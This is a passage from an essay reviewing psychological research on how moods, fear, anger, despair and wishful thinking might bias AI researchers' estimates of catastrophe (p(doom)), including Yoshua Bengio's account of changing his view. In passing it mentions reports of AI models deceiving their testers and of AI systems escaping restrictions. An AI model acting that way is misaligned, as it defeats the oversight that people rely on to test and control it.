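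The difference between sunny and rainy days did not replicate in two much larger tests, which Simonsohn (2015) describes in *Rain & Happiness*. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey and found an effect of practically zero. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless used data from a million Americans and also found no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

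The original effect was also implausibly large. It was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is more than the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed (about 1.5 points). With 84 participants across six combinations of weather and questioning, each group had only about 14 people, and chance can easily produce a large difference between groups that small.

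Weather barely changes people's moods. *The mysterious inefficacy of weather* (Yarkoni, 2015) cites a study of 10 million Facebook users in 100 American cities, in which rain reduced positive posts and increased negative ones by about 1% each. *The effects of weather on daily mood* (Denissen and colleagues, 2008), a diary study of 1,233 people, did find that temperature, wind and sunlight affected negative feelings. But if rain only slightly changes how people feel, it is hard to see how their feelings about the rain could lower their life satisfaction more than losing a spouse does.

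Defenders of the original study can point out that Schwarz and Clore chose days when the weather should have had an unusually strong effect, while the big surveys covered the whole year. Simonsohn replies that the original result came from the rainy days, which resembled the days before them, and not from the first sunny days of spring. Another objection is that the Australians had answered many other questions first and might already have attributed their mood to those. But the Illinois students had also been awake for hours before they were called, making everyday judgments about things like food, friends and lectures.

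Schwarz's better objection is that the 1983 study was about people misreading their moods, whereas the large surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that mood-as-information could be true even though rain does not make people dissatisfied with their lives. The nine tests that Yap and colleagues published in 2017 therefore matter more than the weather surveys, because they examined how mood itself affects judgments of well-being. They did not reproduce the strong effect that the 1983 paper had led psychologists to expect.

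This means mood-as-information has weaker support than its fame suggests, but it does not refute Johnson and Tversky. Most people have thought about how satisfied they are with their lives and can give roughly the same answer on any day, whereas few have thought about how many people die of stomach cancer. An estimate of p(doom) could resemble either answer, depending on how much the person has thought about the question.

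### The tsunami study

In December 2004 a tsunami struck the coasts of the Indian Ocean. Over 600 Swedes, many of them on holiday, died or went missing, and Swedish newspapers and television covered the disaster for months. In *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2008) studied how the disaster affected unrelated expectations. Their participants were students in Sweden who had not been directly affected.

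In the first study, carried out three to five months after the tsunami, 105 students wrote down the first three images that a word brought to mind. The word was "tsunami" for half of them and "round" for the other half. The tsunami group felt worse, with an average mood of −1.11 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with +0.67 in the other group. They also felt more strongly that time and opportunities were running out for them, averaging 4.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.22 in the other group.

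That is a large difference for an exercise that takes a minute or two. But thinking about thousands of sudden deaths could make anyone conclude that life is short, even if their mood didn't change. The second study is more convincing on this point because most of its questions were unrelated to tsunamis. Its 125 participants rated how likely 15 things were to happen to them, such as embarrassing themselves in a job interview, choosing the wrong career, developing gum problems or marrying someone rich.

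The researchers also asked the students who had thought about the tsunami to list other major natural disasters from the past hundred years. Half listed two and half listed six. The table gives the average results. Lower numbers in the last column mean more pessimistic expectations.

| Group | Well-being | Expectations |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder of the tsunami | 4.86 | −0.19 |
| Tsunami and two other disasters | 3.82 | −0.96 |
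| Tsunami and six other disasters | 3.95 | −0.22 |

Students who listed two disasters were much more pessimistic than those who had not thought about the tsunami. Those who listed six were hardly more pessimistic, although their well-being was almost as low as that of the students who listed two. Västfjäll and colleagues think that the students found it hard to come up with six disasters, concluded that disasters are rare and stopped trusting their bad feelings as a guide to the future.

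This result is hard to explain if moods work through memory, because students who listed six disasters had more bad examples in mind than those who listed two, and so should have been the most pessimistic group. It fits better with the idea that people rely on a feeling until they have a reason to doubt it. Still, Västfjäll and colleagues say they cannot tell exactly how the correction happened, and they did not test whether listing disasters affects people who have not been thinking about the tsunami.

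The same exercise might not calm an AI researcher. Västfjäll and colleagues cite earlier research in which people motivated to think carefully about a health risk judged it by the examples they had listed and paid less attention to how hard the examples were to find. A safety researcher who listed six occasions on which an AI system had escaped its restrictions could become more worried, perhaps with good reason. The correction may also be short-lived. Because the students' well-being stayed low, Västfjäll and colleagues expect that people would have to repeat the exercise for each new judgment while the mood lasted.

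A shared disaster could shift a survey's median more than ordinary bad moods do, because it makes many people feel worse at once. On a normal day, some respondents have slept badly and others have had good news, so the effects of their moods mostly cancel out in the median. A survey of AI researchers taken just after a war breaks out or a pandemic begins could produce a higher median p(doom) than one taken six months later, even if nothing had changed in AI. A rise after an alarming incident involving AI itself would be harder to interpret, because the incident could both frighten respondents and give them evidence about the risk.

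### When moods have less effect

The experiments suggest several conditions under which an unrelated mood should matter less. The most important is knowing where it came from. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore point out that moods spread so easily because people rarely pay attention to their causes. Emotions usually come with a cause attached, and someone who is furious with her landlord is unlikely to mistake her fury for an opinion about AI. Once the fury has faded into general irritability, she may no longer connect it with the landlord, and it can then influence other judgments more than it did at its height. (Fear and anger can also push risk estimates in opposite directions, though both are unpleasant.)

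A researcher who knows that he is grieving therefore has some protection against this bias. Someone who has felt flat for months without knowing why is more vulnerable. If he works on AI risk all day, AI is the obvious thing to blame, even if the real cause is a thyroid problem or loneliness.

Some people keep relying on their current mood even after an experimenter draws attention to its true source. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) reviews research that found this in chronically anxious people and in people who pay little attention to their feelings. Other people, believing that a mood is biasing them, sometimes adjust so far that their judgments become biased in the opposite direction. A researcher who knows she is depressed and cuts her p(doom) from 20% to 2% to compensate may have made her estimate worse.

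Having an answer ready should also reduce the effect of mood. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* describes how people asked about their happiness may retrieve an opinion they already hold, and such judgments seem fairly resistant to whatever a study has just made them think about. An AI researcher who has told colleagues for three years that her p(doom) is 15% will probably say 15% on a bad day too.

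But a stored answer may still reflect her mood when she formed it. If she settled on 15% during a miserable winter, she may go on repeating that number long after she has recovered. Her mood could also affect when she revises it, because a report of a new model misbehaving may seem more important when she already feels low. The stability of an estimate from one survey to the next is therefore poor evidence that emotion didn't influence it.

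Careful analysis may also reduce the effect of mood. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude in their review that both integral and incidental feelings have the most influence when people lack other information or have little capacity to deliberate. Answering smaller questions first, as Heninger proposes, would therefore help, provided that mood does not affect each answer. But if mood affects estimates through memory, long reflection could strengthen the effect by giving the researcher time to recall more bad news.

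Low moods may also make people think more analytically. Schwarz and Clore describe experiments in which sad participants weighed the strength of an argument while happy ones did not, perhaps because feeling bad signals that something is wrong and needs attention. They add that the effects of mood on judgment are less controversial than these effects on thinking style. If they are real, the mood that makes a catastrophe feel likely could also make a researcher check her reasons more thoroughly.

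Expertise might also help, but none of these experiments compared experts with beginners. Studies of financial analysts, who forecast for a living, are more relevant to AI researchers. But analysts learn each quarter whether a company earned what they predicted, and AI researchers get no such feedback on extinction. Knowing how the systems work gives researchers better evidence to use in place of a feeling, but no practice in noticing when a feeling has distorted their probabilities.

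Moods have less effect on people who already feel strongly about the subject. In an experiment on charitable giving described in the review, people in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood when the recipient was an anonymous statistical victim. Mood made no such difference when they saw a photograph of a named person. By analogy, an unrelated mood may have little influence on the p(doom) of a safety researcher who dreads extinction. A bad night's sleep could more easily sway an engineer who has never felt anything about the subject. Years of thinking about AI risk may thus make researchers less susceptible to unrelated moods but more susceptible to their feelings about AI itself.

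Nobody appears to have tested these predictions directly. An experimenter could put AI researchers in a good or bad mood with a story unrelated to AI, remind half of them that the story might have affected how they feel, and then ask for their p(doom). One obstacle is how much researchers' answers already vary. If their log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2, a rough guess from the published surveys, then detecting an effect as large as Johnson and Tversky's with 80% probability would take about 550 researchers in each of the two mood groups. Asking the same people twice, weeks apart and in different moods, would take fewer researchers, but many of them would remember their first answer and repeat it.

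## Why fear, anger and despair have different effects

The newspaper stories in Johnson and Tversky's experiments made people feel bad in a general way. People who call a p(doom) emotional usually mean a more specific feeling, such as fear of extinction, anger at AI companies or despair about the future. These feelings are all unpleasant, but each comes with different beliefs about what is happening and what anyone can do about it. Those beliefs could push an estimate in different directions.

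An appraisal is the reading of a situation that goes with an emotion, such as how certain or controllable the situation seems. *Beyond valence*, by Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2000), builds on earlier research in which people recalled emotional events and rated how they had seen them at the time. Frightened people had felt unsure what would happen and thought that circumstances would decide it. Angry people had felt sure what had happened, blamed someone else and thought that people could control events. According to Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency theory, an emotion also makes people read the next situation in the same way, even if the two situations are unrelated.

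Suppose a researcher answers a survey about AI while waiting for a biopsy result. Her fear makes the future seem uncertain and out of her control, so AI seems more dangerous. A colleague answers the same survey, angry because he has just discovered that a rival copied his paper. He knows what happened, who did it and how he will respond. In that frame of mind, AI may look like a problem that determined people can solve. The theory predicts that her p(doom) will rise and his will fall.

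### Tests of the theory

Lerner and Keltner first tested this on 97 Californian students. They measured how prone each student was to fear and anger, then used Johnson and Tversky's questionnaire to ask how many Americans die each year from 12 causes, such as strokes and floods. Students more prone to fear gave higher estimates, and those more prone to anger gave lower ones, when the other trait was held constant. The result for anger was barely statistically significant.

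Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported four more studies. In the largest, 601 students judged how likely various events were to happen to them compared with other people, such as having a heart attack before 50 or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry students were optimistic, like happy ones. In a study of 118 students, the gap between fearful and angry students' judgments was much larger when it was unclear how certain or controllable an event was. AI catastrophe is that kind of event, since experts disagree about whether anyone could control very advanced AI. The fourth study induced the emotions, and angry participants again made more optimistic judgments than frightened ones. Differences in participants' sense of control helped explain the effect.

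The first three of these studies have only partly replicated. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated them with 780 Americans and added hope. Hope is pleasant but, like fear, is associated with uncertainty and little control. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with optimism. A negative number in the last column means that people with more of the trait thought bad events were more likely to happen to them.

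| Trait | Optimism about good events | Optimism about bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Anger | 0.06 | −0.28 |
| Happiness | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Angry people were more pessimistic than others about bad events such as cancer and car accidents. This remained true when Lu and colleagues compared people with similar levels of fear and happiness, although in that comparison angrier people were also more optimistic about good events. Extinction is a bad event, so these results give no reason to expect an angry researcher to have a lower p(doom). The theory also predicted that hopeful people would resemble fearful ones when events were ambiguous, but they did not.

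The 2001 studies and the replication asked people to compare their own chances with other people's, which makes no sense for human extinction. The death estimates from 2000 are closer to a p(doom), but they come from only 97 students. Fear raised risk estimates in all of this research, but the evidence that anger lowers them is much less consistent.

### The September 11 experiment

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a better test, which used probabilities. The experiment was run in November 2001 with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, who took part at home through their televisions. A computer randomly assigned them to anger, fear or sadness, and they wrote about the aspect of the September 11 attacks that most made them feel that emotion. They then saw a picture and heard a recording.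 The anger group's material showed people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, the fear group's warned of anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sadness group's was about a pregnant widow mourning her husband. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the method in detail.

Participants next estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, of eight events in the following 12 months, both for themselves and for the average American. Five concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were ordinary risks, such as catching flu. The fear group gave higher estimates than the anger group. People who were already frightened about the attacks also gave higher estimates than people who were already angry about them. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

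The recording about anthrax contained information as well as something to be afraid of, and one of the eight questions was about taking antibiotics for anthrax, so even a calm person might have raised that estimate. But news about anthrax is no evidence about ordinary risks such as flu, and the emotions affected estimates of those too, according to *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, a review of research on anger by Lerner and Tiedens (2006).

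The experiment also had no neutral group, so on its own it cannot show whether fear raised the estimates, anger lowered them, or both. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) reports a follow-up a year later. According to Lerner and Tiedens's summary, angry participants were more optimistic than both neutral and frightened participants.

Almost everyone's estimates were much too high. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that, on average, people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20% and the average American's at 48%. Anger therefore moved estimates closer to the truth, although the angry participants knew no more about terrorism than the frightened ones.

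Expertise may not protect people from these effects. In later experiments described by WVXU (2015), Lerner angered military and national security experts with a picture of an Islamic State fighter beside the journalist James Foley, whom the group was about to behead. The experts' thinking changed, as civilians' thinking had. The report gave no figures, however, and judging security threats is different from estimating the chance of extinction.

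Whether anger would lower a person's p(doom) depends partly on whether it makes them optimistic about everyone's future or only their own. Lerner and Tiedens argue that angry people expect plenty to go wrong but think they will come through it themselves. An angry researcher might then be confident about his own career and still give a high p(doom). But in the September 11 experiment, frightened participants gave higher risk estimates than angry ones for other Americans and for the country as a whole, which suggests that angry people's optimism can extend beyond themselves.

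### Sad events and angering events

Different emotions may also raise estimates for different kinds of bad event. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reports four studies and finds that people overestimate the likelihood of events that match their particular emotion. Angry participants gave higher estimates than sad ones for infuriating events, such as a used-car dealer knowingly selling someone a faulty car, while sad participants gave higher estimates for sad events, such as a best friend moving away. The second and third studies supported the explanation that people use their mood as information about how likely an event is, rather than that the mood brings matching memories to mind. In the fourth, participants who knew where their emotion came from and tried hard to be accurate overcorrected, which reversed the bias.

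If anger makes infuriating events seem more likely, an angry AI researcher's p(doom) should rise, provided that he pictures the catastrophe as the fault of reckless executives. Appraisal-tendency theory predicts that it should fall, because anger makes the world seem controllable. Both effects could occur at once. He might overestimate both the chance that a company will hide a dangerous test result and the chance that governments will intervene in time. These errors could cancel out, so his p(doom) could look accurate even though both estimates were wrong.

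Sadness and anger also affect what people see as the cause of an event. Lerner and Tiedens describe 1993 experiments in which sad participants judged bad events caused by circumstances to be more likely than angry participants did, while angry participants tended to blame individuals. Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, found that Americans prompted to feel angry gave more causal explanations for the September 11 attacks than those prompted to feel sad. A grieving researcher may therefore find it easier to imagine a catastrophe that nobody chose, in which competition slowly pushes humans out of every important decision, while an angry researcher may think first of a dictator or a dishonest company.

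The same argument may also be more or less persuasive depending on how people feel. DeSteno and colleagues showed people arguments for raising a city sales tax. Angry participants were more convinced by the argument about traffic delays, and sad participants by the one about the suffering of infants with special needs. If this applies to AI, an angry reader's p(doom) would rise most after a warning that companies are gambling with people's lives, and a sad reader's after an essay about children who will never grow up.

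### Estimating a risk and taking one

Many studies of emotion and risk measure what people choose, not how likely they think something is. In *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal* (1999), Rajagopal Raghunathan and Michel Pham compared anxiety with sadness. Anxious participants preferred safer options with smaller rewards, while sad participants preferred riskier options with larger ones. Raghunathan and Pham suggest that anxious people want to reduce uncertainty, while sad people feel they have lost something and want a reward to make up for it. Participants knew the odds in the gambles, so those results reflect their preferences rather than their estimates of probability.

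If two researchers both put the chance of extinction at 10%, the anxious one might therefore want to halt AI development, while the sad one might want to continue in the hope that it leads to a cure for the disease that killed her brother.

Reviews disagree about whether fear makes people more cautious. A 2022 meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik and colleagues, which pooled experiments on emotions unrelated to the decision, found that anger made people more willing to choose risky options but found no evidence of an effect of fear or sadness. An earlier meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues (2020) found that fear went with less risk-taking and higher risk estimates. It also included people whose fear arose naturally and patients with anxiety disorders. Their fear may be stronger than fear induced in a laboratory, but they may also differ from other people in other ways.

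Among Lu and colleagues' 780 participants, more fearful people were more pessimistic overall about what would happen to them (fear and optimism correlated at −0.39). But fear had almost no correlation (−0.03) with their willingness to gamble when choosing between two responses to a pandemic. Choices and estimates therefore need separate measures, and a finding that fear does not change people's choices is weak evidence that it does not change their p(doom).

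### Hopelessness

In psychology, hopelessness is mainly a belief, although despair is often treated as an extreme kind of sadness. Abramson, Metalsky and Alloy (1989) define it in *Hopelessness Depression* as expecting that bad things will happen, or that good things will not, and believing that nothing one does can change this. A grieving researcher may therefore be very sad and still think that AI safety research will succeed, while a colleague in fairly good spirits may be convinced that it will fail.

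The second part of the definition suggests that hopelessness affects people's view of what action can achieve more than it affects their p(doom). Suppose a calm researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% without strict regulation and 10% with it, and that there is a 50% chance governments will adopt it. Her p(doom) is 15%. A hopeless colleague agrees, except that he thinks regulation would only lower the risk to 19%, so his p(doom) is 19.5%. A survey of p(doom) alone would show a difference of 4.5 percentage points, but it would miss that the two disagree by a factor of ten about how much regulation would reduce the risk.

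Lu and colleagues' replication offers some indirect evidence for this. They measured hope with a questionnaire about people's confidence that they could reach their goals. Among people with similar levels of fear, anger and happiness, the more hopeful expected more good events but did not expect fewer bad ones. If the same is true of AI researchers, those with little hope would expect less from safety research without necessarily thinking disasters more likely. But low scores on this questionnaire are not the same as despair, and the questions were about people's own lives.

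Hopelessness could also make people too confident in their estimates. Two researchers may both say 50%, but one considers anything from 10% to 90% reasonable, while the other is sure the answer lies between 45% and 55%. Someone who has already decided that any new safety method will fail sees little reason for a wide range.

For the same reason, a hopeless researcher may dismiss good news. Suppose bad and good reports alternate, and each bad one should triple the odds of catastrophe while each good one should divide them by three. A calm researcher who starts at 50% is back at 50% after every pair. A hopeless researcher who also starts at 50% takes bad news at full strength but gives good news only half its proper weight in log-odds, so he divides the odds by about 1.7 instead of three. After four pairs, his p(doom) is 90%. A single survey at the start would not have detected any difference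 between the two.

### Predictions for AI researchers

The table shows what these theories predict for AI researchers. None of the experiments involved AI, so the entries are predictions rather than findings. "Too high" and "too low" are relative to the estimate the same person would give without the emotion.

| State | Probability of catastrophe | Timing of catastrophe | Chance that action helps |
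|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | Too high | Too soon | Too low |
| Angry | Too low overall, but too high for catastrophes that are someone's fault | Too late overall, but too soon if caused by recklessness | Too high |
| Grieving | Too high, especially for catastrophes that nobody chose | No clear prediction | Too low |
| Hopeless | Slightly too high at first, then higher as good news has little effect | Changes too little after good news | Far too low |

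The predictions about timing follow from those about probability. If a frightened researcher thinks the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, she will expect the total risk to reach 10% in about five years instead of ten and a half. None of the studies measured estimates of when something would happen, so this column is the least certain.

The table also oversimplifies the predictions about action. In the September 11 experiment, frightened people planned more precautions, although fear usually makes events seem harder to control. A frightened researcher might therefore campaign for a pause while doubting it would work. Angry Americans were more likely to favour aggressive policies, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*. An angry researcher may similarly expect too much from suing AI companies or shutting them down, and too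 little from cooperating with them.

Some of these effects should last longer than others. In *Beyond valence*, Lerner and Keltner argue that an emotion stops influencing other judgments once the problem that caused it is solved, even if people still feel it. They cite an experiment in which anger about a crime made people punish unrelated wrongdoers more harshly, but only if the original criminal had escaped punishment. Anger about a copied paper may therefore stop affecting a researcher's p(doom) once the journal retracts the copy. Fear of AI should affect it for longer, because the cause of that fear has no foreseeable end.

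Most researchers will not fit into just one row of the table. Among Lu and colleagues' participants, fear and anger had a correlation of 0.54, so people prone to one tended to be prone to the other. If the two emotions push p(doom) in opposite directions, a survey that measured only distress could find no effect because the two effects cancelled out. To detect them, the survey would have to measure fear, anger, sadness and hopelessness separately, and ask about timing and the value of action as well as p(doom).

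## Wishful thinking, denial and motivated pessimism

A feeling can influence a person's estimate even if she never lets herself feel it. The charge of denial is that people settle on a low p(doom) because a high one would be painful to live with. For those who build AI, part of that pain may be guilt. Such denial would be a form of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants.

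The simplest way to avoid a painful conclusion is not to look at the evidence for it. An engineer who skips every report of models deceiving their testers has no reason to change her estimate of the risk. A colleague who reads the reports may still hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard, rejecting an alarming experiment because its scenario was artificial but accepting a reassuring one with the same flaw.

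A person can also accept the danger but move it into the distant future. Suppose a researcher thinks superhuman AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. If he gives it a 90% chance of arriving within 30 years, his p(doom) for that period is 18%. If he gives it a 10% chance, his p(doom) is 2%. He can therefore divide his estimate by nine without changing his view of how dangerous the technology is.

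### Yoshua Bengio's account

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, has described something like wishful thinking and denial in himself. He read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that humanity could lose control of superhuman AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio wrote that he had understood the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally". He kept feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, so the danger seemed distant.

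When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but over the next month or two it impressed him more and more. By the summer of 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He told Time that it was like learning that "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone", and he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He thinks that because most people want to see themselves as good, it hurts them to suspect that their life's work may be destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments.

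Bengio's account is unusually candid, but it is one person's memory of his own motives, written after he changed his mind. He also had respectable reasons for his earlier view. The systems in his laboratory in 2019 were incompetent compared with people, and a careful scientist should look for the failures of a new system. A researcher who wasn't avoiding anything could have held the same beliefs in 2019 and revised them in 2023, when the evidence changed. The best sign of avoidance is that Bengio accepted Russell's argument but didn't ask what it meant for his own work.

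Bengio's feelings may also have pushed his estimate up. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes his change of mind as more emotional than intellectual, because he was thinking of his one-year-old grandchild, who would be only 21 in 20 years. The grandchild gave him no new evidence about AI, but love for the child could have made him stop ignoring evidence he already had, which would have removed a bias. It could equally have made the danger seem more likely than the evidence justified. Bengio acknowledged that his own thinking was probably still biased, and he urged people with strong positions on both sides to explore the emotions behind their certainty.

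Bengio's outlook has since changed again. Goldman (2026) reports that his new research had shifted his view of AI safety "by a big margin". In 2023 he had no idea how to solve the problem, but in January 2026 he told Fortune he was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, which his organisation, LawZero, is trying to do. He remains worried about what companies are building. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several dangers had been only theoretical until the past year and warned against "total denial". He was still alarmed in November 2026, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

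These views are compatible, since a solution can exist without anyone adopting it. But his advice also applies to his own optimism, because anyone would find it comforting to believe that the problem has a solution and that their own team has found it.

### Does wanting something make it seem likely?

If denial lowers p(doom), then wanting an outcome should make people think it more likely. The evidence for this desirability bias is weaker than most people would guess. In the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures do not show that hope caused the predictions. Supporters may have known more about their own candidate's strengths, or some may have backed the man they expected to win. Similarly,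 if people who build AI have low p(doom)s, it may be because people who thought AI dangerous chose other careers.

Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers controlled which outcome people wanted. In the oldest, from 1951, children drew from packs of cards after learning what share of the cards had pictures. When 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected to draw a picture if it would win them a point, and none expected to if it would lose them a point. Adults showed a much smaller effect. The table gives the averages across studies.

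| What people had to give | Setting | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no prediction | Games of chance | 841 | Odds of predicting it were 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or level of confidence | Games of chance | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations (no effect) |
| A probability | Contests and other realistic events | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations (small) |

The difference probably arises because someone who knows that half the cards have pictures can answer "50%", whereas someone who has to say yes or no must guess. The odds favor neither answer, so they may choose the one they want. Five later experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) supported this explanation. So a researcher who wants AI to be safe may answer "no" when a journalist asks whether it will kill us all, and still give the same p(doom)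 as a colleague with no such wish.

Experiments on realistic events are more relevant to AI than those on card draws, because participants can't calculate the odds. In two experiments, people whom a researcher had just assigned to a darts team rated its chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did. Across the five experiments on realistic events, the average effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. If AI researchers' log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2, an effect of that size would lower a p(doom) of 5% to about 3.4%. However, the results of the five experiments varied widely, and one found an effect in the opposite direction.

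The effect may be larger for p(doom). Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that events will prove them right or wrong, but people forecasting extinction don't expect to be embarrassed by the outcome. Expertise may not help either. Massey et al. (2011) proposed that experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones but also gives them more ways to justify the prediction they prefer. An AI researcher knows many more technical reasons to dismiss a frightening result than a member of the public does.

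### Wishful thinking about bad outcomes

Most of these experiments offered people a possible gain, but p(doom) is the probability of an outcome people fear. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people that tested whether fear leads to wishful thinking. In the first, participants briefly saw a striped pattern and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answer could not affect the shock, and they earned more money for being right, so they had an incentive to report what they saw. In later experiments, the threat was a loss of money.

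Across the first four experiments, participants tended to see what they hoped to see, correctly identifying 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones. The gap ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points and was larger when the patterns were hard to make out. In the fifth experiment, the gap appeared when participants stood to lose money but not when they stood to gain it, which may explain why earlier researchers, who mostly used prizes, found little evidence of wishful thinking.

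Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking when evidence was frightening and ambiguous, as the evidence about AI catastrophe is. Two of their results weaken the charge of denial. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking, so the horror of extinction need not produce an equally extreme bias. And when participants in the shock experiment stated how confident they were, the bias was real but tiny. On average, they gave a probability of 48.6% to having seen the dangerous pattern, when the true rate was 50%.

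Larger rewards for accuracy reduced the bias only when people could use extra effort to get a clearer view, for example by counting coloured dots. Larger rewards made no difference when the pattern had already vanished from the screen. By analogy, telling a researcher in denial to try harder to be objective may achieve little unless she has something specific to check.

### Good news, bad news and a long dispute

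Wishes could also affect how people revise their estimates. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that people tend to think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others, a pattern he called unrealistic optimism. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues proposed that this optimism persists because people learn more from good news than from bad. Participants in their study estimated their own chance of suffering a misfortune, such as burglary, then learned how often it happens to people like them and estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the reported rate was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

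Critics argue that unbiased people could produce both results. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes the argument that Harris and Hahn, who also worked on the deadly apples experiments, made about Weinstein's finding. Suppose a disease will strike 5 people in 100 and everyone knows who they are. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the 95 healthy people answer −1, because their risk of zero is only slightly below the average of 5%. The other five answer +3. The average answer is −0.8, which looks like optimism although everybody is right. The same paper reports five studies that tested for a bias caused by people's wishes and found none.

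In 2016 Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues made a similar criticism of Sharot's method. Suppose two women each have an alarm that halves their odds of a burglary. One thinks that 50% of people suffer a burglary, so she puts her own risk at 33%. The other thinks that 10% do, and puts hers at 5%. Both then learn that the true figure is 30%, which puts each woman's own risk at about 18%. The first woman lowers her estimate by about 16 points, and the second raises hers by about 12. Both had misjudged the average by 20 points and corrected the mistake perfectly, but the one who received good news changed her estimate more.

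Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the bias appears for pleasant events as well as unpleasant ones, and that people come closer to ideal reasoning after good news than after bad. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, used the critics' formula to calculate how an unbiased person would have revised each estimate. The participants' actual revisions showed an optimism that the calculated ones lacked.

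The critics then tested events that are neither good nor bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, found the same lopsided updating for these events, which wishful thinking cannot explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, repeated the test with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent, and found no such pattern. They also reanalysed the critics' data from 500 people. With three of the four methods they tabulated, they found an effect only in the first of the four experiments. When they pooled the experiments, the effect was close to statistically significant with those three methods and significant with the fourth, so the reanalysis doesn't refute the criticism.

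The most useful evidence comes from *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022), a study that Shah co-wrote. It found that healthy people revised their estimates of unpleasant events more after good news than after bad, while depressed people did not. Good news about an unpleasant event always means a lower probability, so the healthy group's pattern could reflect either optimism or a general readiness to revise probabilities downwards. Pleasant events could separate the two explanations, because good news raises their probability, but the study's results for those events were inconclusive.

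### What threat does to the bias

Fear may stop selective updating, if selective updating is real. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, told 19 people in London that they would soon have to give a speech on a surprise topic before a panel of judges. Another 16 expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then did Sharot's task, in which the misfortunes had nothing to do with public speaking. The essay group learned more from good news than from bad, while the frightened group learned about equally from both because they took more account of bad news than the essay group did.

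Garrett and colleagues also tested 28 firefighters on duty in Colorado. The more anxious they felt, the less they favoured good news (a correlation of −0.51). In one analysis, anxious firefighters also learned less from good news, so fear might replace an optimistic bias with a pessimistic one. Both groups were very small, and Shah and colleagues dispute the method.

This seems to contradict Engelmann and colleagues, who found that a threat produces wishful thinking. The results possibly differ because Engelmann's participants were judging the thing that threatened them, so a hopeful answer brought relief, whereas believing that burglary is rare wouldn't calm someone who is dreading a speech. If this is right, a researcher who is anxious about a job interview may take alarming news about AI more seriously than usual, while one who is frightened of AI itself may look for reasons to dismiss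 it. Nobody has tested this with judgments about AI, and the two studies' tasks differ in many other ways.

The best supported of these effects is the influence of wishes on yes-or-no predictions of chance events. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about threats in all four of their experiments on shocks and losses, and again in a fifth, but one team ran all five. People seem to learn more from good news about unpleasant events than from bad news, though perhaps not because they want to. The finding that this pattern fades under threat needs to be tested in a much larger study. Wanting AI to be safe could plausibly lower someone's p(doom) from 5% to 3%, but none of this evidence suggests that it could lower it from 50% to 1%.

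### Motives for pessimism
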